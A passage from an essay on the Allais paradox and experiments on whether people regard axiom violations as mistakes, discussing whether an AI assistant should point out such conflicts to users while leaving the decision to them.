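The trader's victim is in a harder position than Jacob because the victim's preference changes halfway through. Gustafsson distinguishes six ways such a person might keep to the plan and rejects all of them.

| Version | What happens when the trader offers $3,000 | Gustafsson's objection |
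|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | The person refuses it while preferring it | Choosing against one's overall preference is irrational |
| Revision | The person now prefers the gamble | Needing new preferences to escape suggests that the old ones were irrational |
| Constraint | The person can no longer accept it | People can break their plans, and binding oneself would be an extra option |
| Second-order | A separate wish to be steadfast wins out | A person's overall preferences should already include this wish |
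| Fine-grained | The person values an outcome more for having stuck to the plan | A past decision alone gives no reason to care about the plan now |
| Conservative | The person keeps the plan unless they prefer to drop it | They do prefer to drop it, so this does not help |

Defenders of resolute choice can answer that the plan is worth keeping because it gave the person a better prospect than they would have had without it. Gustafsson accepts that this is a good reason for making the plan, but he objects that once the first draw has succeeded, the person would rather take a certain $3,000 than the gamble. This objection is strong against anyone who judges each decision by what is left to gain, but resolute choosers reject that way of judging, so it is unlikely to persuade them. Ordinary users seldom meet such a trader, so little of this affects them. If a user did meet one, an assistant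 that respected their preferences could still help by reminding them of the plan.

### Errors by whose standard?

Someone who favours correcting the choice might accept that some people have good reasons for A and D but still want to help everyone else. Richard Thaler, the economist who wrote *Nudge* with Sunstein, says they "just want to reduce what people would themselves call errors". To do this, an adviser must work out what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and perfect self-control. Many behavioural economists assume that the result would be consistent preferences, which bias normally hides.

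Sugden doubts that these hidden preferences exist. In a 2016 paper with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, he criticised the assumption that a person who chooses inconsistently has an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences. Economists who assume this have generally not explained what kind of thinking would produce those preferences. Without such an explanation, an adviser has no grounds for expecting that a user's preferences would be consistent once their biases were removed.

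Dietrich and colleagues test the idea on Savage by looking for the error behind his choice of D. He had not misread the offer, which stated every sum and percentage, and he had not lost self-control. Nor had he made a slip in reasoning, because he had answered by instinct. Afterwards, he looked at the problem differently. Someone who sees the offer in percentages is likely to compare a 90% and an 89% chance of nothing, which seem almost the same. With tickets, it is easier to notice the one in a hundred on which C pays and D does not. Savage understandably trusted the second view, since he had built his theory in those terms.

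The car radio example raises the same difficulty, since Savage never explained why the buyer should judge the radio's price by itself and not beside the price of the car. Economists often explain why people turn down small, favourable bets by assuming the opposite, that people are too sensitive to small sums considered alone.

Dietrich and colleagues conclude that Savage's reasoning was sound for him. He followed a rule that seemed right to him and approved of where it led. But his reasoning gives outsiders no method for finding errors in other people's choices. Suppose an assistant takes a user through Savage's steps. She accepts the ticket table, finds that she would keep the sure money, and concludes that she prefers C. She now has two opposite preferences about the same pair of gambles, and one will probably fade. Her preference for D may be the one that lasts, or it may fade and then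 return the next time she sees the percentages. Savage's new preference lasted because he approved of the view that produced it, and an assistant cannot assume that the user approves of it too.

### Whose decision it is

Even if the assistant is right about what the user should do, the choice is still the user's to make. LSE's *Identity Threat* describes Tina, who judges herself better than Ursula at choosing an educational path and steers Ursula's decision about where to study. Ursula can admit that Tina knows more about education and still resent what she did, because the decision is now less fully Ursula's own. Cholbi, in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, develops a version of the view that paternalism is wrong because it replaces a person's own judgement with someone else's.

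Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that even giving someone reasons can be paternalistic, although it leaves them free to disagree and philosophers commonly treat it as the respectful way to change a mind. Good reasons can be paternalistic and insulting when the speaker doubts the other person's ability to recognise or weigh them for themselves, conveys that doubt, and intrudes on a matter that is theirs to decide. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) agrees that this happens but attributes the wrong to the persuasion going against the person's will.

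The second account is easier to apply to an AI assistant because it depends on whether the user wants the argument. Tsai's account depends on the speaker's distrust, and it is unclear whether a language model distrusts anyone, although a developer who designs one to challenge every violation might. Someone who has asked for help planning around two decisions has not asked for a review of their consistency. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is a form of epistemic paternalism, which means interfering in someone's inquiry for the good of their understanding. An uninvited argument about the Allais pattern fits that description, because the assistant takes up the user's attention and decides for them what they should be thinking about. If they then switch to C, they cannot be sure that they would have chosen it without the assistant, even if C is the better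 choice.

This objection is weaker than it may sound. It no longer applies once the user asks whether their choices are consistent, and a single sentence intrudes far less than a page of argument. It also applies mainly to persuasion, because giving the correct figure to a user who has misread the odds doesn't reduce their independence.

### The user who would have wanted to know

A policy of respect treats two different kinds of user the same way. One has thought about certainty and regret and would keep A and D whatever the counterargument. The other hasn't noticed that the two choices conflict, and would readily drop one and be grateful if someone pointed this out. The second user has made a mistake in Nielsen and Rehbeck's sense. An assistant that only helps with choices as made will help this user carry out a decision they would reject if they saw the conflict, and they may never find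 out. If Savage had taken his lunchtime answers to such an assistant, it would have helped him plan around a gamble that he later gave up.

None of the arguments for respecting the choice makes it good for the user to remain unaware of the conflict. Allais's standard was the considered judgement of people who can defend the rules they follow, and a user who does not know about the conflict has had no chance to form such a judgement. Sugden argues that an adviser should not decide which choice was the error, but users can decide that for themselves once they know about the conflict. The autonomy argument is also a reason not to stay silent, because an assistant that says nothing because it expects the user to be confused or upset has judged what they can handle without consulting them.

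## The case for pointing out the conflict and leaving the decision to the user

Some users who choose both A and D would be glad to drop one, while others have good reasons for both. The assistant can't tell from the choices alone which kind of user it is helping, but it can find out by pointing out the conflict and letting the user decide what to do next.

### A test that needs the user's answer

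On Gilboa's account of rationality, this response is more than a compromise between correcting users and respecting their choices. He considers behaviour irrational for a person if they would want to change it after seeing it analysed, so the same choices can be irrational for one person and rational for another. Choosing A and D was irrational for Savage, who wanted to change one of those choices after working through the tickets, but not for Allais, who understood the conflict as well as anyone and still defended the pattern.

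The assistant can't apply this test without explaining the conflict to the user, because the result depends on how the user reacts to the explanation. It could try to predict the reaction, which would be fairly safe for some axioms. Gilboa, Rouziou and Sibony (2018), in *Decision Theory Made Relevant*, find it hard to imagine a serious businessperson who rejects transitivity or turns down a dominant bet, but they add that not all of the theory's principles are as compelling. For the Allais pattern, a prediction is much closer to a guess, since Savage and Allais ended up disagreeing about it.

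The test is whether the user wants to change something, so the assistant can't use it to decide for them. A user who says "I can't defend both of these" still has to say which one to give up.

Leaving the decision to the user can also produce better choices by the standard of expected utility theory. Consider again the user who gains or loses 0.09 depending on which choice they give up. Suppose an assistant always persuades the user to give up one of the choices, and it picks the right one 55% of the time. The average gain is 0.009. Now suppose the assistant only points out the conflict, half of users change a choice, and those who do are right 70% of the time. The average gain across all users is 0.018. These percentages are invented, and the comparison depends on users knowing their own tastes better than the assistant does. If they have no idea how much more $5 million is worth to them,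 they will do no better than chance.

Gilboa's test is looser than Nielsen and Rehbeck's definition of a mistake, which requires the person to understand the axiom. Gilboa describes someone who keeps the Allais pattern because they did not follow the explanation, and he counts that person as rational too. This is a problem for an assistant, because every user would count as rational if the explanation were bad enough. The assistant should therefore explain the conflict as clearly as it can and answer any questions. But continuing to explain until the user gave in would be a way of correcting them.

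### Decision theory as a conversation

In the 1950s, decision theorists hoped their theory would give managers the right answer to almost any problem. Gilboa and colleagues think it has not done so and is often more useful as a framework for a conversation between a theorist and the person deciding. They illustrate this with three invented conversations, in which the theorist has less authority each time.

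1. A sales manager wants to assign 12 salespeople to 12 new territories at the lowest travel cost. There are about 479 million ways to do it. The manager supplies 144 cost figures and an algorithm finds the best assignment. If the manager's intuition favours another one, it cannot be better and is probably worse.
2. A fund manager feels like buying a particular share. The theorist doesn't know whether it will rise, but can work out what the manager would have to believe about the market for the purchase to be the best choice. The manager may find those beliefs reasonable, or so extreme that the plan no longer looks attractive. The theorist judges whether the reasoning holds together, and the manager supplies the beliefs and makes the decision.
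3. A Facebook executive is considering whether to buy Instagram, cannot say exactly what the goal is and refuses to put probabilities on the future. The theorist offers other ways to reason, such as comparing the worst cases, using ranges of probabilities or looking at similar decisions in the past. The executive decides which of them is acceptable, so even what counts as a justification is open to negotiation.

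The theorist in the Facebook conversation accepts a comparison with a psychotherapist, though one "who uses formal models".

In the fund manager's kind of conversation, the Allais user can't justify choosing both A and D, because no belief about their own tastes makes both choices consistent with expected utility theory. In the Facebook kind, they can ask for a different model, such as Buchak's, which can justify both. An assistant that reports only whether the choices fit expected utility theory has chosen that theory for the user.

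Gilboa and colleagues wrote both sides of these conversations, so the conversations illustrate a way of helping but are not evidence that it improves decisions. Gilboa and colleagues do give one practical reason to want the help. A manager whose decision turns out badly may have to justify it to a superior, a regulator or a court, and would rather not have to admit that the reasoning was inconsistent. A user investing a relative's savings is in a similar position, and might keep both choices but still be glad to have an explanation ready.

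### A flag for the Allais user

An assistant could put all this to the user in a short message:

> In the first offer, you chose $1 million for sure over the gamble. In the second, you chose a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. Each choice is fine on its own, but together they conflict with a rule that some people want to follow and others reject. The rule is that if two options have a part in common, that part shouldn't affect which one you choose. Your two offers differ only in such a part, an 89% chance that pays $1 million in the first offer and nothing in the second, whichever option you take. A reason to follow the rule is that your choice can't change what you get in those 89 cases out of 100. A reason to reject it is that in the first offer, those cases are part of what makes the million certain. You could switch to the gamble in the first offer, switch to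 the 11% chance in the second, reject the rule, or leave everything as it is. I'll help with whichever you prefer.

The opening lets the user check that the assistant has understood the offers and the choices. If either the user or the assistant has misread a figure, the error should show up here, and correcting it may remove the conflict. The user also learns that neither choice is wrong by itself, since people who hear of a conflict may start looking for the choice that is wrong.

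The message describes the rule in terms of the user's own offers and leaves out its name, its inventor and the word "irrational". Gilboa's test depends on what the user thinks of the analysis. If the assistant mentioned that Savage, a famous statistician, had changed his mind about the same problem, a user might switch out of deference to him, or refuse to switch only because they felt insulted.

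The assistant needs to give both Savage's reason for following the rule and Allais's reason for rejecting it, because a user who heard only one would be reacting to half of the argument. The reasons are about equally long, and the assistant should vary their order between users in case people give more weight to whichever comes first.

The rule doesn't determine which choice should change, so the user needs to see both possible changes. Otherwise the assistant could present Savage's own solution as if it followed from the rule. The last two options both keep A and D, but a user who rejects the rule is violating it intentionally, while one who leaves everything as it is may be short of time, undecided, or happy to keep both the rule and the choices that break it. That user shouldn't have to invent an opinion about decision theory to continue the conversation. Nielsen and Rehbeck similarly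 let participants revise either their choices or the axiom, without arguing for either. The assistant ends by offering help so that the user knows it will still cooperate if they keep A and D.

If the user replies "I don't know, how would I decide?", they have asked for more analysis. The assistant can then go on to the single question that Savage reduced both offers to, and offer Buchak's way of looking at the problem alongside it.

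### What developers' rules imply

OpenAI's revised Model Spec comes close to recommending that a model point out the conflict and leave the decision to the user. OpenAI wants models to use good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. One such situation arises when a user asks for help planning around two decisions and has said nothing about consistency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, which here would mean admitting that people dispute the consistency rule.

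The passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the Spec warns against a model that follows instructions only literally or tries to win immediate approval, and against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". An assistant that silently plans around A and D risks the first failure, and one that assumes the user would prefer C on reflection commits the second. Mowshowitz also reports that the model should check with people when it expects that they might not endorse their request on reflection. This goes further than permitting unrequested advice, because the model is expected to check.

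It is less clear whether this applies to the Allais pattern. The Spec invites a model to raise what a user has overlooked only "when appropriate", and the Allais user knows every sum and percentage and has overlooked no consequence of either choice. They may have missed a relation between the two choices, but the passage doesn't specify whether that counts as relevant information, or how hard a model may argue once the user asks for its opinion. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases, and its angry email example seems open to the same complaint.

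Anthropic's constitution is the corresponding document for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. Guidance based on character probably leaves more to the model's judgement of each user, including whether they would welcome an uninvited remark about consistency.

### Limits on how far a system may shift preferences

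Explaining a conflict can change what people want as well as what they know. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that people form their preferences partly through interaction, so an AI system that talks with them regularly cannot avoid influencing those preferences. They propose that a system should pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being only within limits on how it changes the person.

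One of these limits applies to the size of the change. Let Δ(t) be the distance, at time t, between the preferences the person is expected to have with the system and those they would be expected to have under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. The system must satisfy two conditions:

- Δ(t) never exceeds a maximum δ.
- The sum of Δ(t) over the whole period never exceeds a budget B.

Kanwal and Tran describe the first condition as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits how far the person may be from the baseline at any moment. When a system cannot observe preferences directly, they suggest comparing how likely the person is to take each action in a fixed decision.

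Suppose the probability that a user chooses D is 0.9 if the assistant says nothing, 0.7 after the flag and 0.3 after a long argument for C. If the distance is the change in probability from saying nothing, the flag causes a shift of 0.2 and the argument a shift of 0.6. A maximum of 0.3 would allow the flag but not the argument. A shift of 0.2 would use 2.0 of the budget if it lasted ten steps and 0.2 if it faded after one.

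These figures are invented, and Kanwal and Tran leave the values of δ and B open. They also leave open the baseline, which matters a great deal. For education, they suggest that the right comparison may be with a human tutor. If the baseline for financial decisions were a good human adviser who would have mentioned the conflict, the flag might cause no shift, and an assistant that kept quiet would depart from the baseline.

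A limit of this kind also doesn't account for why someone changed their mind. A user who realises that the 89 tickets had distracted them may move just as far as one who gave in because the assistant sounded confident. Kanwal and Tran also require that, at the end of the period, the person not be strongly dissatisfied with what happened compared with a readily available alternative. This resembles Gilboa's test, but an assistant could meet the requirement by persuading the user to approve of whatever it had recommended. The limit on influence helps to prevent this.

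Their rule on factual errors fits the Allais problem better. A system should not increase the expected error in beliefs that shape a person's preferences, and it may help to reduce such errors where there is reliable evidence. The rule covers only factual error and not moral disagreement, and Kanwal and Tran advise caution where the evidence is limited. Consider three things that a user might believe:

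- "The gamble in the first offer has a 10% chance of paying nothing." This is false, and the assistant can correct it.
- "My two choices both fit the rule about shared parts." This is false too, as simple arithmetic shows, so the assistant can point it out.
- "I don't want to follow that rule." The assistant has no fact with which to refute this. It isn't a moral claim, but it is a judgement about what to care about, and the reasons for excluding moral disagreement seem to apply to it as well.

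On this reading, the rule supports telling the user that the choices conflict but doesn't authorize the assistant to say that the user must resolve the conflict. Kanwal and Tran use a different argument to reach a similar position, recommending that a system unsure of someone's preferences keep that person's options open. Their proposal is a theoretical sketch, and developers would need ways to measure and forecast changes in preferences before they could check whether a message follows it.

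### Selection, trust and nuisance

Kanwal and Tran write that systems which structure interaction are "never neutral", and that includes an assistant sending the message above. A long conversation about money may contain many conflicts. A user might refuse a small favourable bet but accept a large one, and give different answers about a pension depending on whether the assistant described gains or losses. The user will pay attention to whichever conflict the assistant raises. If it mostly raised cases in which people had taken the safe option, it could push them towards risk without recommending any.

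An assistant that speaks up only when someone breaks an axiom introduces a less obvious kind of selection. A user who chooses A and C gets no message, although they might prefer D after considering Allais's point about certainty. By Gilboa's test, C would then have been irrational for them. Sending messages only to people who break the axioms therefore favours the axioms, even if the wording is balanced. An assistant can reduce this bias by raising a conflict only when both choices are still open and a lot depends on them, and by offering Allais's argument to anyone who asks whether their consistent choices are wise.

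Even balanced wording influences the user somewhat. To explain the rule, the assistant has to divide the certain million into an 89% part and an 11% part. A similar division in the ticket table led Savage to see the offers differently. A user who had thought of A simply as "a million for sure" has moved slightly towards Savage's view by the end of the second paragraph.

People also tend to mention a problem when they think someone should do something about it, so a user may hear "these choices conflict" as "you should change one". Cheng and colleagues describe people treating language models as all-knowing authorities on subjective personal questions. In 68,000 prompts from two public datasets, they found that this use increased between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger users. A user who sees the assistant this way may look for a hidden recommendation in a balanced message,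 and the more people defer to AI advice, the less free they will be in practice to leave things as they are. Cheng and colleagues attribute the habit partly to how models behave, which developers can change. For example, an assistant could ask how much the user values certainty before it gives either reason.

Constant flags would also annoy users. People reverse themselves over phone contracts and restaurant orders, and many of these reversals are random wavering that would disappear if they chose again. A user who received four paragraphs about each one would soon stop reading them, and would then miss a message about something important, such as their savings. For most conflicts worth raising, one sentence and an offer to explain would be enough, and a user who declines has lost only a few seconds. Users should also be able to turn these messages off. Newsroom America lists support for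 human agency among the Spec's new defaults, and users can normally change defaults.

If an assistant flags fewer conflicts, users who have seen it point out one may take its silence about others as approval. Developers could reduce this risk by publishing the rules for when their models point out conflicts. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says a core reason for the Spec is that more people should be able to understand AI and help shape it, and publishing these rules would serve that aim.

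## Whether people regard their own violations as mistakes

When an assistant points out a conflict between a user's choices, the user still has to decide whether it matters. Researchers have been putting people in that position since the 1960s. MacCrimmon's *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates* (1968) tested axioms very close to Savage's. Mongin reports that the participants were 38 business people, who faced simplified financial decisions involving five axioms. In the Allais-type problem, they first chose between the options in each pair. They then read two written answers, supposedly from earlier participants, one defending choices that satisfy independence and the other defending the Allais pattern because of the value of certainty. The business people wrote down which answer they preferred and why, repeated the process with small variations, and finally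 discussed their reasons with the experimenter in person.

In MacCrimmon's interviews, participants moved towards the axiom. This is weak evidence that they had discovered a mistake, because an interviewer who is only explaining an argument can easily seem to be recommending it. MacCrimmon also did not report how many of the people who moved made final choices that matched the reasons they gave.

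In a 1979 experiment with Larsson, MacCrimmon dropped the interviews and asked 19 people to rate general decision rules from 0 to 10. A rule favouring a sure gain scored higher on average than the rules of expected utility theory. Even the ten people whose Allais-type choices all obeyed the theory rated its rules below the one favouring a sure gain. But the average ratings were all fairly high, which Mongin takes as a sign that people tend to agree with whatever rule they are reading.

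### Letting a rule choose

Nielsen and Rehbeck designed their experiment to separate real approval of an axiom from a general willingness to agree. They recruited 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, who earned about $14 each. Any decision could determine a participant's payment, including the decision to accept an axiom.

In the first stage, the computer presented each axiom as a rule that could make a choice for the participant. Coloured circles stood for gambles paying between $0 and $30, but participants did not know which gamble each colour stood for. For transitivity, the rule was that if you choose black over grey and grey over white, we will choose black over white for you. After at least 30 seconds, participants either accepted the rule or kept the choice for themselves. Accepting it meant giving up control over a choice, which people generally dislike.

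The six axioms were dominance, transitivity, independence, branch independence, consistency and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Consistency requires a person who chooses one gamble over another to make the same choice when the pair comes up again. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires a person who picks an option from a set to still pick it after one of the other options is removed.

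One of the experiment's problems shows how people break this last axiom. A participant might choose a 40% chance of $6 over a 20% chance of $10. If a 20% chance of $7 is added as a third option, the same participant might switch to the 20% chance of $10. The new gamble is plainly worse than the $10 gamble, so there is no reason to want it, but it makes the $10 gamble look good by comparison.

Each axiom also had a "control axiom", which reversed its conclusion. Under reversed transitivity, someone who chose black over grey and grey over white would get white instead of black. A person who accepts that rule is probably confused, tired of choosing or trying to please the experimenter. On average, about 85% of participants accepted each real axiom and about 10% accepted each reversed one. Acceptance of the real axioms ranged only from 82% for branch independence to 90% for dominance.

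In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between gambles, many of them adapted from earlier studies in which people often broke the axioms. People who had accepted an axiom were no better at following it. They broke it in 30% of the relevant choices, compared with 24% for people who had declined it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the third stage, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the choices they had made. The screen showed the rule beside the choices and explained what the rule would have picked. Participants could change their gambles, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone. There were 468 conflicts with the real axioms:

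- In 47%, the participant changed the gambles to fit the axiom.
- In 13%, the participant dropped the axiom and kept the gambles.
- In 37%, the participant left the conflict standing.
- In the remaining 3%, the participant did both or made changes that still broke the axiom.

When participants' gambles conflicted with a reversed axiom, they changed the gambles in only 20% of cases and dropped the axiom in 35%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations of the standard axioms can be mistakes by people's own standards, though they decline to say that violations are mistakes in general.

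The 47% averages very different results. Participants changed their gambles in 79% of conflicts with consistency but only 29% of conflicts with dominance. The experiment had four dominance questions, which produced 194 of the 468 conflicts. If each axiom counted equally, the average would be about 57%.

One pair of questions had the form of the common ratio effect, though none was Allais's own problem. The first choice was between $10 for sure and an 80% chance of $13.50, and the second was between a 25% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $13.50. In the online appendix, Nielsen and Rehbeck list 37 conflicts between these choices and the independence axiom. Participants resolved only 15 of them, 11 by changing their gambles to fit the axiom and four by dropping the axiom. They left 21 as they were, and in the remaining case the participant made changes that did not remove the conflict.

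### The conflicts that people left standing

A conflict that a participant leaves unresolved counts as neither a mistake nor an intentional violation. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that many participants who did this were tired. People left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time they could revise their choices for a given axiom and 40% the last time, though this difference could be due to chance. In a version of the experiment that charged $1 for declining a rule, the share rose from 33% to 65%.

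Tiredness is unlikely to be the only reason people keep a choice that conflicts with a rule they accept. Some may not understand the conflict, and others may think the rule is good in general but still want an exception. An assistant should respond to each differently, because a tired user may want to come back to the question later, a confused user needs a better explanation, and a user who wants an exception needs nothing more.

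Many participants valued the chance to revise their choices. Before showing them any conflicts, the experimenters asked them to choose between having their revised choices count towards payment and receiving an extra dollar. Forty-six percent preferred the revised choices for at least one axiom, and the rest apparently preferred the dollar. A dollar was a real sacrifice in a study that paid about $14, so a good number of users might welcome a message about a conflict.

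In a follow-up online experiment with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested only independence, which 75% of participants accepted, while 25% accepted its reverse. When shown where their gambles conflicted with a rule they had accepted, participants changed the gambles to fit independence in 31% of cases and to fit reversed independence in 31% of cases. If people revise equally often for a sensible rule and an absurd one, their revisions are poor evidence that they regard breaking the sensible rule as a mistake.

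The online participants also took a cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Those with below-average scores changed their gambles to fit the independence axiom in 36% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those with above-average scores did each about equally often, at 27% and 30%. People who changed their gambles made their first click after about 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that the quick decisions may show a strong preference for the axiom. They could equally come from people who saw a rule on the screen and went along with it. An assistant that corrected users would find it hard to tell those who prefer the axiom from those who are going along with it, because both would agree promptly.

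### Checking each axiom against its reverse

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reviewed 86 papers that cite Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. They found that 55 used it as evidence that people see their violations as mistakes and are willing to revise them. Few of those papers examined whether this held for every axiom, so Bayle and colleagues checked this in the original data.

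They changed the method of analysis in two main ways. The original comparison between real and reversed axioms had pooled all six axioms, and it counted a participant who broke an axiom four times as four separate cases. Bayle and colleagues instead worked out a single revision rate for each person and each axiom that the person had accepted and broken:

revision rate = (violations before − violations after) ÷ violations before

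Here "violations" means the share of relevant questions in which the person's gambles broke the axiom. If someone broke an axiom in two questions out of four and then corrected one, the correction rate is (0.50 − 0.25) ÷ 0.50, or 50%. The researchers then compared the average rate for each axiom with the average for its reverse. Some people will adjust their choices to fit any rule they have accepted, so only the difference between the two rates is evidence about the axiom itself.

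The difference was clear for transitivity and for independence of irrelevant alternatives. Bayle and colleagues found no reliable difference for independence, dominance, branch independence or consistency, and they conclude that there is no evidence that people regard violations of these four principles as mistakes. Branch independence is borderline, because the difference is reliable under the original statistical method.

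The lack of a difference between the consistency axiom and its reversed version means little because there were few cases to compare. Only 5% of participants accepted reversed consistency, and they had just seven conflicts, compared with 52 for the real axiom. Participants changed their gambles in 79% of those 52 conflicts and never simply dropped the axiom, which looks very much like people correcting mistakes.

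The positive result for transitivity also has a weakness, because most of the conflicts were easy to spot. Of the 41 transitivity conflicts, 32 came from a list of choices between one gamble and sure amounts rising from $14 to $16.50, where someone might take the gamble over $16 but take $14.50 over the gamble. Nielsen and Rehbeck could not build a matching list for reversed transitivity, so the comparison uses different questions for the two rules, and the mistakes under transitivity were easy to correct.

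Bayle and colleagues then tested independence of irrelevant alternatives in a new, larger experiment. They recruited 451 people in the United States through an online platform and preregistered their analysis plan. The axiom passed again, with participants correcting an average of 21% of their violations of it, compared with 7% of their violations of its reverse.

Both figures are far below the original laboratory's averages of 71% and 17%. Online participants may have paid less attention. In the new experiment, 78% accepted the axiom and 51% accepted its reverse, so at least 29% accepted two rules that contradict each other. Even so, this axiom has the best evidence behind it, and people who had accepted it left most of their violations uncorrected.

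### Too complicated to see, or understood and rejected?

Bayle and colleagues think the differences between axioms may come from complexity. Transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives involve choices between simple gambles. The rules for dominance, independence and branch independence involve mixtures, which the instructions compared to a spinner that lands on one gamble or another. People find mixtures harder to evaluate, so they may not see that they have broken a rule even when told so on screen.

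Consistency does not fit this account. It is the simplest of the six axioms, yet it shows no reliable difference from its reverse. Bayle and colleagues attribute this to how few people accepted the reversed version, which is a fair reason to set the result aside.

They also suggest that people who violate independence are rejecting it. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation from complexity, because a person who cannot see the conflict hasn't rejected the axiom. Nor does leaving a conflict unresolved show that someone rejects the axiom. Participants left 49% of their dominance conflicts unresolved, slightly more than the 47% for independence, even though dominance was the most popular axiom in the original experiment and almost nobody defends breaking it.

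A clearer explanation from an assistant can help only users who have not seen the conflict. Experiments in which people read arguments for and against the axiom are a better way to tell whether they are confused about it or reject it.

### A version in which most clear violations were intentional

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, ran the experiment at the University of Bonn with three main changes to the design and came close to the opposite conclusion. Their main results come from 237 participants and four axioms: dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence.

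1. They left out the reversed axioms, because a standard axiom may look more attractive next to an absurd one. They also called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules.
2. They showed which numbers from 1 to 100 would produce each prize. Participants could therefore see what both gambles would pay on the same draw, and whether they might regret their choice.
3. They let everyone revise, including people who had declined an axiom or had never broken it. Participants reviewed all their choices for an axiom together instead of one conflict at a time.

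The branch independence problems closely resembled Allais's. In one of them, participants first chose between €15 for sure and a gamble with a 50% chance of €15, a 30% chance of €24 and a 20% chance of nothing. Later they chose between a 50% chance of €15 and a 30% chance of €24. The second pair is the first pair with a 50% chance of €15 replaced by nothing in both options, so branch independence requires the same preference in both pairs.

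The way prizes were assigned to numbers gave participants a possible reason to disagree. If a number from 21 to 50 came up, someone who had taken the sure €15 would miss out on an extra €9. In the second pair, someone who had chosen the €15 gamble would get nothing on those numbers and miss out on €24. A person who dislikes regret could therefore choose the sure €15 in the first pair and the chance of €24 in the second. This breaks branch independence, which depends only on prizes and probabilities. It does not break Savage's sure-thing principle, because the numbers on which the two options pay different prizes are not the same in both pairs.

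Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and obeying it, and as intentional if the person ended up declining the axiom and still breaking it. With 237 people and four axioms, there were 948 cases. In 59% of them, the person never broke the axiom, and another 16% were unclear. Of the remaining 240 clear violations, 167, or about 70%, were intentional.

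They also classified participants as making mistakes or as violating axioms intentionally, but only if all of a person's violations were of that kind. This left more than half of the participants unclassified. Among the rest, about 24% never broke an axiom, 24% made only mistakes, and 52% (about 23% of all participants) broke at least one axiom intentionally.

Dominance was the exception. Participants accepted it more often than any other axiom, at 83%, and 45% of its clear violations were intentional, which is not significantly different from half. For branch independence, only 40% of participants accepted the axiom, and 91% of the clear violations were intentional. If we take these figures at face value, most people who clearly resolve an Allais-type conflict keep their choices and reject the axiom.

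### Why the experiments disagree

Removing the reversed axioms may have made people less willing to accept the real ones. Average acceptance was 85% in Ohio and 61% in Bonn, where the reversed axioms were left out. But Herweg and colleagues also changed the pictures, the name and the language, and illustrated each axiom with choices between ice cream sundaes. They did not test the removal separately, so its effect on acceptance is unknown. Without the reversed axioms, the experiment also cannot measure how many people would accept any rule they were shown.

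How the gambles were displayed made little difference to the balance between mistakes and intentional violations. Herweg and colleagues gave another 112 people the same problems in the Ohio format, which lists only prizes and probabilities. The intentional share of clear violations was 83% for transitivity, 71% for consistency and 86.5% for branch independence, similar to the main results. None of the 112 violated dominance, so there was no share to compare. The better gamble was obvious once the prizes appeared in order. If an assistant notices a user choosing a dominated option, it may only need to lay out the two options this way.

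The choice of problems probably matters more than the display. One of the Ohio dominance problems offered these two gambles:

| Gamble | Low prize | Middle prize | High prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% chance of $2 | 5% chance of $16 | 85% chance of $19 |
| Second | 5% chance of $2 | 5% chance of $3 | 90% chance of $19 |

The second gamble dominates the first, but a person who compares them column by column notices $16 against $3 and may choose the first. Herweg and colleagues liken such problems to optical illusions. They chose their own problems because regret gives people a reason to break the axioms. For example, a person might violate transitivity by choosing a sure €9 over a gamble that could pay as little as €3, choosing that gamble over a riskier one to avoid missing a larger prize, and choosing the riskier gamble over the sure €9 because it could pay €24. Experimenters will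 tend to find mistakes if they look for illusions and intentional violations if they look for reasons. Neither set of problems is a sample of the choices people bring to an assistant.

The largest measurable difference between the two studies comes from whose revisions they count. Suppose Anna and Ben both break an axiom and would change nothing if asked to review their choices. Anna had accepted the axiom, so both research teams treat her conflict as unresolved. Ben had declined it, so Nielsen and Rehbeck never ask him to revise anything, while Herweg and colleagues count his violation as intentional.

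Ben's case is common. The percentages Herweg and colleagues report imply that in 118 of the 167 intentional violations, the person had declined the axiom at the start and stuck to that. In the other 49, the person had accepted the axiom and dropped it at the review. Of the 73 mistakes, 71 came from people who had accepted the axiom at the start. So when people who had accepted an axiom clearly resolved a conflict, they changed their gambles 59% of the time and dropped the axiom 41%. The comparable figures from Ohio are 79% and 21%. The two experiments still differ, but by much less than their headline figures suggest.

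Herweg and colleagues ran this check for each axiom. When they counted only people who had accepted the axiom at the start, the share of violations that were intentional fell to a little under half for transitivity and consistency, and to 63% for branch independence. For dominance, mistakes now clearly outnumbered intentional violations.

People like Ben are the most likely to reject the axiom, so leaving them out biases the result towards finding that violations are mistakes. But someone can decline to have a rule applied to their choices without thinking the rule is wrong. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has little to gain by accepting it. Ben may approve of transitivity and simply like making his own choices.

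The consistency results suggest that the intentional group includes people with no objection to the axiom. In the Bonn problems, consistency was measured by comparing gambles that had the same odds but paid out on different numbers, so regret could explain a change of choice. The Ohio format had no such numbers, and participants answered exactly the same question twice, so regret about particular numbers could not explain different answers. Yet 71% of the clear violations still counted as intentional. Many of these people may hardly have cared which gamble they got. An assistant that treated such a choice as a considered rejection of the axiom would be reading too much into it.

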